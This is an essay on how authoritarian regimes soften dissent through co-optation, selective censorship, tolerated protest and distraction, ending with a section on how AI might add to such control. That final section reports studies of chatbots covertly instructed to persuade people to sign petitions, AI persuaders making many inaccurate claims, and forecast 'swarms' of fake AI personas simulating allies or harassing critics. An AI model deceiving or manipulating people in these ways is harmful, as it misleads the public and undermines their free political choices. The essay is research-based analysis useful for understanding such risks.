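A dictator's survival has many causes, so other researchers have studied a possible mechanism more directly, by testing whether co-opted politicians keep their supporters from protesting. Reuter and Robertson (2015), in *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that they do, more for money than for representation. A leadership post in a regional parliament brings chances to profit, and an opposition politician who gets one demobilises his followers in return. Reuter and Robertson tested this with data on leadership posts in 83 Russian regional legislatures and two new datasets on opposition protest. They concluded that handing out posts helps reduce protest, and so may prolong authoritarian rule. If they are right, protest can fall because followers have lost their organisers, even if those followers are no happier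 than before.

A thesis on the same question, *Reducing protest through elite co-optation?*, found that the answer depends on the party. It covers 76 Russian regions in the winter of 2011–12, when many people protested against a fraudulent parliamentary election. The Liberal Democrats and A Just Russia each protested less where they held regional posts. Posts made no difference to the Communists, who helped to organise 110 of the 481 protests, compared with 45 for the Liberal Democrats and 12 for A Just Russia.

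Even for the Liberal Democrats, the link between posts and protests was weak. The simple correlation was −0.18, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Regional bosses may have given posts to party branches that already protested little, in which case the posts rewarded quiet rather than caused it.

Rulers can win over politicians with policy concessions as well as economic benefits. Tavana and York (2025), in *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, analysed 150,000 votes cast by members of Kuwait's National Assembly over its whole history and found that both made members more likely to vote with the government. A member who trades his vote for a policy may have got something for the people who elected him, so some of what looks like managed dissent is ordinary bargaining.

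A government can also divide protesters from the public. Russian authorities decide which rallies to authorise. Katerina Tertytchnaya of University College London studied the effect of a refusal, using records of authorised and unauthorised protests and a survey experiment, and found that refusing a permit makes it harder for protesters to win support. A government can therefore weaken a protest by making it illegal, even before police arrive.

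### What Chinese censors leave alone

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, asked whether Chinese censors were trying to suppress criticism or to stop people acting together. During the first half of 2011, their software collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors read them, and later checked which had been removed. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game. Censors removed about 13 percent of the posts.

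Online discussion comes in bursts, so the researchers identified 87 bursts and the event behind each. When the event was a protest or something else that might bring people together, censors removed a share of posts that was on average 27 percentage points higher than outside the bursts. The share was 1 point lower when the event was a government policy and 4 points lower for most other news.

Whether a post attacked or defended the government made no measurable difference to whether censors deleted it. Censors deleted about 80 percent of posts on three events the researchers studied closely: Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing over housing demolition in Fuzhou. They deleted only about 10 percent of posts on the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. They left up a furious attack on the officials of one named city, but took down a post that condemned the Fuzhou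 bomber and praised the government's housing policy. They also deleted a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had no political content but had set off panic buying. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed all the time.

King and colleagues describe the Chinese as "individually free but collectively in chains". Granovetter's thresholds suggest a reason for this. Criticism may make people angrier, but people learn from news of a protest how many others are already acting. King and colleagues also suggest that criticism is useful to the government, which can learn from it what people think of policies and local officials.

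That may overstate the freedom. The study acknowledges that it could not measure self-censorship or the effect of arrests and threats, and it did not cover posts that keyword filters had blocked in advance. Some scholars also dispute the explanation. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts it with research that found the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) reanalysed the data and argued that the government had asked for much of the tolerated criticism through public consultations. The data also come from before Xi Jinping took power, and the government has become less tolerant since.

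The study shows what the censors were trying to do, but it cannot show that the Party would have been in danger if they had stopped censoring.

### Why a ruler might want small protests

China had 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010, or almost 500 a day, according to a sociologist whom King and colleagues cite. Its government still did not seem close to falling. In *Regularizing Rioting*, Lorentzen (2013) uses a formal model and a close study of China to argue that a government without competitive elections or a free press may gain by tolerating small protests about wages or land, and even by encouraging them. Such a government has trouble finding out which groups are dangerously discontented and which local officials are misbehaving, and these protests can reveal both.

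Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that employers in 10 of 100 factory towns have stopped paying wages, but the central government doesn't know which 10. If it does nothing, each of those towns will eventually revolt, and each revolt will cost 100. Settling the wages in advance costs 20 per town.

Ignoring the 10 unpaid towns costs 100 per town, or 1,000. Paying all 100 towns to be safe costs 20 per town, or 2,000. If the government lets workers protest, it learns which 10 towns are unpaid and can pay only those, for 200. Disruption costs another 5 per protest, or 50. Policing the protests and stopping them from spreading costs 3 for each of the 100 towns, or 300, which brings the total to 550.

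The best choice depends on how common discontent is. Let p be the share of towns with unpaid workers. Then the cost per town is

- 100p for ignoring everyone,
- 20 for paying everyone,
- 3 + 25p for tolerating protest and paying those who protest.

Tolerating protest is cheapest when p is between 4 and 68 percent. Below 4 percent, there is too little anger to justify the policing. Above 68 percent, nearly every town needs paying, so the government has little reason to allow protests. Lorentzen reaches the same general conclusion, that protests should be most frequent where discontent is neither too high nor too low. A rise in protests may therefore not mean that people are angrier or that the regime is weaker, because the government may have started to allow them.

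Protest must also carry some risk. If marching were safe and always brought some benefit, the 90 contented towns would march too, and the government would learn nothing. If it meant ten years in prison, even unpaid workers would stay at home. Officials therefore need to keep the risk in between, which may be one reason they tolerate protest informally instead of granting a right to it.

This fits well with what King and colleagues found. A government that wants to hear from workers in one town, but does not want workers in the next town to hear from them, would tolerate their strike and delete posts about it.

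### When the strategy fails

All of this depends on protests staying narrow, with workers in each town demanding only their own wages and not joining forces with other towns. But a national policy can give everyone the same grievance at once. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, a city under lockdown, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The government stayed in power, but within weeks it dropped most of the restrictions, a larger concession than settling a local wage dispute.

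A stolen election is even more dangerous for a ruler, because it wrongs millions of voters on the same day. If opposition parties are permitted, those voters also have a candidate to defend. In Serbia in 2000, mass protests forced Slobodan Milošević from power after he tried to deny an opposition candidate his victory.

The ruler also has to be able to keep meeting demands, as the Russian police discovered when they stopped backing those of their own unions. But when protesters get money, other towns that see this may decide to protest too. In China people say that a big disturbance gets a big settlement and no disturbance gets none.

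Information has to reach someone who will use it. King and colleagues note that Chinese local officials' performance reviews take into account how much collective action happens in their area. An official who wants promotion therefore has a reason to silence complainants before his superiors hear of them, so the central government may know least about the places it has most reason to worry about.

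Dividing the opposition by winning over its leaders fails when followers don't need those leaders or have others to turn to. For example, giving a party boss a committee post achieves little if his members will protest without him.

### Consultation without power

A channel that never changes anything can still be risky for the ruler. Greg Distelhorst (2017), in *The Power of Empty Promises*, argues that in China such channels can encourage activism rather than lead disappointed people to give up, because activists can publicise the failure. Under rules in force since 2008, Chinese citizens may ask government offices to disclose information, but the offices often refuse. In 2012 a student, Liu Yanfeng, asked officials in Shaanxi province for the salary of Yang Dacai, a local safety official who had been photographed wearing different expensive watches. The officials refused, and the press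 reported their refusal. A court jailed Yang for corruption the next year.

Liu had acted legally, using the government's own procedure, and the refusal made better news than the salary might have. His request drew attention to a promise that the government had not kept, whereas Marcuse thought that taking part in such procedures only helps to prove that liberty exists. The tactic needs journalists who can report the refusal, and Chinese journalists have less freedom to do so now than in 2012.

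For *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), Rory Truex ran a survey experiment in which he showed a random selection of Chinese internet users the websites where the national legislature invites comments on draft laws. Those who saw the websites were more satisfied with the regime and thought the government more responsive. But the effect appeared only among less educated people without political connections.

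Truex assigned people at random, so his result is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons of regions or dictators. But he measured opinions in a survey, and a person who thinks slightly better of the government might still join a strike over unpaid wages.

Distelhorst and Truex could both be right, since the same channel might reassure most people while giving a few determined ones, like Liu, a refusal they can publicise.

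## Do comfort and distraction make people less likely to resist?

People who use a complaints forum are still dissatisfied. Huxley thought rulers would be safer if nobody wanted to complain, and that pleasure would achieve this better than fear.

It is hard to test whether entertainment makes people less likely to resist, because people choose their own entertainment. If viewers of light comedy support the government more than viewers of current affairs do, the comedy may have calmed them, or calm people may prefer comedy. Researchers therefore look for cases where entertainment or news reached some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their politics. Several good studies do this, but most measured what people thought of their government or how they voted, and few measured whether anyone protested.

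### Entertainment and support for the government

By the 1980s most East Germans watched West German television, and the communist authorities had given up trying to stop them. Many Western scholars assumed this weakened the regime, since viewers saw a richer and freer country every evening in their own language. But people around Dresden, in the south-east, couldn't receive the signal because of the terrain and their distance from Western transmitters.

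In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this accident of geography to estimate how the programmes affected viewers' opinions. Their data came from a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, conducted by an East German youth research institute between November 1988 and February 1989. In the Dresden district, 64 percent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with only 2 percent in the seven other districts, where 65 percent watched every day.

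Viewers and non-viewers supported the regime about equally. That comparison is misleading, though, because people who disliked the regime may have tried harder to get a picture. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared places instead, and allowed for the fact that a signal did not change everyone's habits. In its simplest form the calculation is

effect of watching = (average support with a signal − average support around Dresden) ÷ (share watching with a signal − share watching around Dresden).

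About 98 percent of respondents in areas with a signal watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with about 32 percent around Dresden, a difference of roughly 66 percentage points, or 0.66. Watching had an estimated effect of 0.22 on feeling "closely attached to East Germany", on a scale from 1 to 4. That figure is the difference in attachment between the two areas divided by 0.66, which implies that the areas differed by about 0.14. The estimate applies to people who watched if they had a signal and would not have watched otherwise.

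After adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller found that watching raised support by about 0.2 to 0.26 points on each of three statements, which covered attachment to the country, belief in Marxism-Leninism, and whether the authorities used political power in ways that matched the respondent's views.

The calculation works only if Dresden was otherwise much like the rest of East Germany. Kern and Hainmueller checked two dozen characteristics, from housing space to air pollution, as well as the results of the 1946 elections, and found nothing unusual about Dresden. East Germans moved to another county about once every 64 years on average, so few can have moved to get better television.

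The most likely explanation is that the programmes made dull evenings more bearable. Watching raised young people's satisfaction with their leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The programmes may also have put some of them off West Germany by showing crime and unemployment there, but the evidence for this is weaker.

East Germans also tended to apply for exit visas more often where television reception was poor, even though applicants could lose their jobs. In 1988, people in the Dresden district filed 16.4 applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within the district, counties without a signal averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year from 1985 to 1988, while those with at least partial reception averaged 2.82. However, this comparison covers only 16 counties. Television was also clearly not the only influence, since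 East Berlin had a rate of 11.8 in 1988 despite good reception.

Residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish. When the postal authorities ordered them to remove it, local party officials and the mayor objected that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

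Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, Mediaset, reached some parts of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s, when it showed only entertainment. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that when Berlusconi entered politics in 1994, his party did better among people who had received the network early. This advantage lasted for five elections and came mainly from the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. People who had watched as children were also less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and Durante and colleagues think this made them more receptive to populist rhetoric.

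This partly supports Tocqueville's fear that people lose the habits of citizenship through disuse, but it is not evidence that viewers became obedient. In 1994 Berlusconi was a newcomer running against established politicians. That autumn about a million people marched in Rome against his plan to cut pensions, and his government fell in December.

### Why satisfied people may still revolt

In the East German survey, whose last responses came in February 1989, 78 percent of respondents largely or fully agreed that they felt closely attached to their country. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched against the government in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

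Leipzig had Western television and Dresden mostly did not, but Dresden had large protests that October too. Many scholars had credited Western news with spreading the revolt, since East German television at first ignored it. Holger Kern tested this by again comparing areas with and without a signal, and The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that he concluded Western broadcasts had not helped spread it. *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, by Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, likewise reports no evidence that Western television played an important part in mobilising people. It seems to have made East Germans somewhat fonder of their government but to have had little effect on whether they protested against it.

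Some of the 78 percent may have been lying. The institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn, and a third of respondents were willing to disagree that the authorities used power in ways that matched their views. But people who had lived all their lives under a secret police may not have believed their answers were anonymous. This matters less for Kern and Hainmueller's result, which compares places. Lying would distort it only if people in Dresden were more or less honest than people elsewhere.

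The survey could have been accurate and still given no warning. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, thousands of East Germans left that way, and it became clear that the Soviet Union would not send tanks to save its allies. All of this could happen without anyone liking the government less than before. In Granovetter's model, a person who would never join fifty marchers may join seventy thousand, and a question about satisfaction doesn't measure how many others that person is waiting for.

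An average is also a poor guide to the minority who might act first. About 21 percent of the young people in the survey did not feel closely attached to East Germany. If the same share of the whole population felt that way, that was more than three million people, many times the number needed to fill the centre of Leipzig.

A sharp fall in satisfaction may well be a reason to expect unrest. Gallup's polls classed 29 percent of Egyptians as "thriving" in 2005 and only 11 percent in 2010, although the economy had grown, and in early 2011 Egyptians overthrew Hosni Mubarak. High satisfaction measured while protest still looks hopeless is a much weaker reason to expect calm, because it doesn't show what people will do once they see a chance of success.

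### Access to news and the wish to read it

Entertainment might also protect a ruler by taking up time people could have spent learning something damaging about him. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether Chinese students would read forbidden news if they could. They recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, set aside those who already used software to bypass censorship, and gave a random two-thirds of the rest free access to the open internet for 18 months.

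Only 55 percent of the students with free access and no further encouragement activated it. When Chen and Yang gave 100 randomly chosen students free subscriptions to a Chinese video service, 86 percent activated them within a week. Students who used the open internet regularly but had no encouragement spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but almost none of that time on foreign news sites. They may have seen some news on Facebook or Twitter, where the researchers could not observe what they read.

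Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students with free access to read blocked news sites. For two months they sent newsletters about the sites, which made little difference to what the students read. For the next two months they paid the students $2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes about stories on the Chinese-language site of the *New York Times*. There were only four quizzes, but the students went on reading the site for more than a year after the payments stopped. At the end, 23 percent of the encouraged group paid to keep their access.

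Reading foreign news lowered students' trust in the central government by 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with students who had not been reading it. They also rated the government's political performance 1.3 points lower. Of the students who had not been reading foreign news, 21 percent planned to attend graduate school abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who had. But those who read foreign news were no more likely to report joining a protest.

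This last result is difficult to interpret. If distraction had been the main thing keeping these students from protesting, giving them the information might have led at least a few of them to protest. But protesting in Beijing is dangerous, and the experiment did nothing to make it safer, so sceptical and well-informed students could still have good reasons to stay at home. Even before they got access, the students were not especially trusting. About 69 percent said they did not completely trust the central government, and the figure was almost the same when Chen and Yang used a method that concealed individual answers.

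Their lack of interest in news may not have been the government's doing, either. Plenty of people in free countries would also choose a video subscription over a newspaper. Even paying American subscribers to the *New York Times* spent only about 13 minutes a week on its website, according to figures Chen and Yang cite. Low demand for political information is pacification only if someone deliberately keeps it lower than it would otherwise be.

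There is some evidence of this in China, where students who had not read foreign news underrated how much they could learn from it. That is an easy mistake to make when it has been blocked since childhood. Yang, who grew up in China, says in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that growing up with a blocked internet could be "quite a powerful force" in keeping demand low. The government may have reduced demand for foreign news just by blocking it for long enough, without having to plan every distraction.

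Such an arrangement can be stable but fragile. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know too. Using this figure in a simple model, Chen and Yang found that free access alone would not inform most students, even if many more had it. If every student also got the encouragement, the news would eventually reach all of them. The model assumes that the government would not respond, though in practice it probably would.

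Outside the laboratory, the arrival of the internet has often weakened support for governments. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with maps of fast mobile internet coverage. As coverage in a region grew, approval of the government fell on average. Fast mobile internet also brings games, videos and gossip, so approval should have risen if amusement reliably pacified people.

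The fall occurred only where governments did not censor the internet, and it was larger where they censored newspapers and television. People with mobile internet also became more aware of real corruption, for example after the Panama Papers exposed politicians' offshore accounts in 2016. In Europe, as mobile internet coverage spread, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them. The study covered opinions and elections, so it leaves open whether people became more willing to strike, but losing votes can remove a government where elections are genuine.

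These results seem to conflict with the Beijing experiment, where access alone had almost no effect, possibly because the students in Chen and Yang's study had to leave the Chinese sites they used every day and go looking for news. On an uncensored phone, a story about a corrupt minister can turn up among the football results, and a friend may forward it.

Western television could inform East Germans as well as entertain them. Using the same gap in reception, Hartmann found that access to Western reports on pollution could increase people's concern about it and affect whether they were active in environmental groups. The same broadcasts may have made viewers' evenings more pleasant while making them less satisfied with the air they breathed. A government that allows foreign entertainment for its calming effect may therefore have to accept some activism, unless it can keep the reporting out.

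### Distraction on purpose

West German broadcasters did not intend to help the East German regime, which spent years fighting them before it noticed any benefit. In 1961, party youth squads were still tearing down aerials that pointed west.

There is direct evidence from China of intent to distract. In 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a south-eastern district of about 470,000 people, where officials had been posing as ordinary citizens online. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 of the officials' posts and estimated that the government as a whole produces about 448 million a year. About 80 percent of the extracted posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. None of the posts in a random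 sample of 200 argued with the government's critics, although journalists and scholars had generally believed that this was what these writers did.

The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent an alert at 5:30 p.m. By 8:00 it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects including local economic development. Praising the local economy might give people something else to read without telling more of them about the riots, as arguing would have done.

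The case for distraction is weaker for some of the other bursts. The largest, with more than 18,000 posts, came at the Qingming festival, when Chinese families tend their ancestors' graves. King and colleagues point out that people have often used the festival to protest, and that officials are wary then. But officials might well write about dead heroes on a day for remembering the dead even if they weren't trying to distract anyone.

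The emails are also only weak evidence that distraction works, though they are strong evidence that a state is attempting it. Of the posts that King and colleagues could trace to a specific site, 53 percent were comments on government websites, where angry people may not spend much time. The officials were also reporting to superiors who could count posts more easily than they could measure whether those posts had distracted anyone.

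### Better lives and substitutes for them

Whether a benefit meets people's demands or substitutes for meeting them depends on what they were asking for. If a government raises wages and strikes become less common, the workers may have got what they wanted rather than been pacified. In the invented town from earlier, cheap heating is a real improvement for a family that was cold, but it does nothing about the incinerator next to the school.

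West German television was a real improvement for young East Germans with few cinemas and restaurants, so they understandably became happier with their free time. They also became more approving of how the authorities used political power, which is more surprising because television had not given them any more of that power. This part of the effect looks like a substitute for political power, unless Western news had persuaded them that their own system compared well, which Kern and Hainmueller's evidence supports less strongly. The withdrawn visa applications in Weissenberg are harder to classify. A satellite dish may have been enough to keep people who wanted to leave because life was boring, but it did not give anyone a vote in a free election.

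One way to separate the two is to see whether people remain satisfied once they know more. The Beijing students thought less of their government after reading foreign news, which suggests that some of their earlier approval depended on ignorance. But people can become dissatisfied by reading more negative news as well as by learning the truth, and the students' new opinions weren't always more accurate. They expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at about 3,046, lower than the other students did, and it closed at 3,307.

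The difference also matters to a ruler. Higher wages remove one of a worker's complaints, but people who have only been distracted from a complaint may remember it when something changes. In August 1988 the East German leadership legalised most private satellite dishes, partly because officials had warned that removing them would cause serious trouble. By February 1989 residents of the Dresden district had registered 203 dishes and were waiting for approval of another 250, but the government lost power before the end of that year.

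## What could AI add to these methods?

Soft control has usually needed a lot of people. The Okhrana paid agents to sit in workers' meetings, and officials in Zhanggong wrote tens of thousands of comments themselves, though the Trust depended on a few convincing men. AI could do some of this work for a state or a company. It might detect discontent early, steer people towards harmless action, answer them individually, and simulate allies or opponents.

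Most of the evidence comes from persuasion experiments, many of them by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their three large studies cover petitions, what makes chatbots persuasive, and how AI compares with expert human persuaders. All three recruited paid participants through the same website, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated studies would be.

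### Noticing discontent early

A controller that wants to appease people before they organise has to find out who is unhappy and about what. Informers hear only what people say in front of them, and frightened people may lie in surveys. People put many of their complaints in writing, but no government office could read more than a small part of what a whole population writes. Language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read far more.

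Researchers already rely on this ability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o for much of the counting of factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Professional fact-checkers also counted a sample, and their counts closely matched the model's, with a correlation of 0.87. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which side each participant had argued, and found that 17.3 percent of those asked to argue against their own opinion had not done so.

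Cheap software that monitors what people write could change a government's reasons for tolerating protest. In the simplified version of Lorentzen's model, 10 of 100 factory towns had unpaid workers, and letting people protest to find those 10 cost the government 550 in total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software can monitor what people write for 1 per town. If it finds all 10 towns, the government spends 100 on software and 200 on wages, or 300 in total, and no longer needs the protests to find them.

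Each town the software misses saves 20 in wages but leads to a revolt that costs 100, so it adds 80 to the total. With three misses the total is 540, and with four it is 620. The government would then do better to keep letting people protest.

The software could easily miss that many. Workers who know that officials read their messages may stop complaining in them. If online complaints reliably brought money, contented workers would complain too.

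Knowing what people think is also different from knowing what they will do, as the Okhrana found with Gapon's Assembly. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) forecast that groups of AI agents could map online communities, follow their discussions and infer from members' reactions how they intend to vote. But voting is easier to predict than a strike, because it happens on a known date and most people have done it before.

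### Steering people towards harmless action

Once a controller knows who is unhappy, it can offer them something to do that doesn't threaten its power, such as signing a petition or filling in a consultation form. Getting people to take part used to require recruiters they trusted.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can do this kind of recruiting, in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant had a text conversation with a chatbot, averaging about five exchanges and seven minutes. In most conversations, the chatbot had instructions to persuade the person to sign a particular petition without revealing this aim. In the rest, the control group, it discussed a non-political subject such as recycling or antibiotics.

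The petitions were real and came from British campaign groups, on subjects from nuclear war to the treatment of mother pigs. To count as having signed, a participant had to open a separate web page, enter a name and email address, agree to receive updates from the group and click a button.

The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants. Those whom the chatbot had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. They also gave the campaign group about 8 pence more from their bonus payment, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation where it was when they could switch it to another charity. They did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money, though this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

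The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and used several newer models. The chatbot raised signing by 19.7 points, but its effects on opinion were small. Support rose by 0.15 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) for the petition and by 0.18 for the group behind it.

In the September experiment, conversations that raised support for the petition more did not produce noticeably more signatures. Across 15 versions of the conversation, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but produced about the same number of signatures.

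In March the researchers compared eight approaches a chatbot could use, and found a correlation of 0.18 between changing opinions and getting signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot mix all the approaches raised them by 23.7.

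Fifteen versions and eight approaches are too few to rule out a moderate link between opinion change and signing, especially as all eight approaches worked about equally well at getting signatures. The correlations also compare types of conversation rather than individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. But other evidence suggests that the two effects are separate. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose most among those who had.

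Those existing supporters matter most to a controller, because they are the people who might otherwise strike. In the invented town, a chatbot could invite every resident who complains about the incinerator to sign a petition that the council has no duty to consider. If signing satisfied them, the council would have diverted its opponents with very little effort.

The experiments more or less ended with the signature, though, so they can't show whether signing replaces stronger action or leads to it. One of the March approaches relied on the idea that people who make small promises go on to make larger ones. Everyone who signed also agreed to receive the campaign group's emails, and a group can use such a list to recruit for its next protest march, so a controller would probably want to run the petition itself.

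### Answering people individually

Thomson's colleague who calmed critics of the Vietnam War could meet only a limited number of delegations each week. Holding one 14-minute conversation with each of a city's 100,000 adults would take about 23,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 14 full-time staff, while a chatbot could do it in an afternoon.

Such conversations can change opinions, at least for a while. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared people the model had tried to persuade with people it had not. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent.

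Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Giving the model information such as a person's age, party and reasons for holding an opinion added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interaction either, which conflicts with the larger British study. Huxley expected a science of individual differences to make control efficient, but knowing more about each person has so far helped much less than he imagined.

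AI models were more persuasive when they gave more information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

The claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

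A controller would not need the largest model. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of later training. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one of those GPT-4o versions. A local party or an angry resident might therefore be able to afford a model nearly as persuasive as a ministry's.

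AI was also more persuasive than expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The expert groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues everyone argued about. The last column of the table gives the change in opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

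| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers | A four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | Another 8 hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

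AI did better than each of these groups, by 4.1 to 8.2 points. Its advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

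In another test in the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to AI or to canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

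Elections are a harder test, because most people already have a view of the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than traditional video adverts usually do. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations moved people towards the candidate they liked less, even in the run-up to the contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which leaves its effect in a real campaign uncertain.

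However, a person with a grievance may want something other than an argument. Residents of the invented town could come away from the council's chatbot feeling well treated and well informed while the incinerator goes ahead. George Ball's colleagues treated him in much the same way, but unlike the residents, he had a post to protect. The residents may be just as angry after the conversation as before it.

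### Simulating allies and opponents

People deciding whether to join a strike look at what others are doing and guess what they think. A controller that could invent some of these other people could influence both what they see and what they guess. It could make a popular cause look unpopular, or create a fake opposition group, like the Trust, for real opponents to join.

The Trust had to rely on people who could play a part for years, and simpler imitations have often been unconvincing or have reached few people. Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency as their baseline, a Russian operation whose staff ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust.

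Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove some of these limits. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared aim while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were often detected because they posted the same text at the same time. Agents with different habits and styles would be harder to detect, and they could spend months becoming familiar members of an online community before trying to influence it.

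Such a swarm might persuade people that most of their neighbours hold an opinion that hardly any of them hold. It might also harass a critic through thousands of apparently unconnected accounts until the critic withdraws from public life, which would be closer to intimidation than to soft control.

Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. Platforms lose money if users stop believing that other users are real and leave, so they have some reason to intervene, though perhaps only enough to keep people from leaving. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes true swarms from sets of fake personas that humans still direct, and describes fully autonomous swarms as "not yet proven to be widely deployed". Covert operations have reportedly begun to use AI in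 conversations with the public, but this does not show that they run swarms.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on a single simulated ally. In the study, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party or the other, and that either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant had chosen. The researchers wanted to find ways to reduce hostility between the parties.

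When the chatbot posed as a member of their own party who disagreed with them, participants felt less warmly towards the party and thought its members' views were further from their own. Their opinions on the issue did not change. At least four weeks later their feelings had recovered, but they still saw a wider gap between their own views and their party's than people whose simulated fellow member had agreed with them.

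That last effect is the most relevant to managed dissent. A simulated ally who disagrees could encourage people to hide their real views (preference falsification) by making them feel outnumbered, without changing their opinion of the government. But the experiment measured beliefs about a large political party, and the effect may not carry over to a group like a picket line, where people can ask their workmates what they think.

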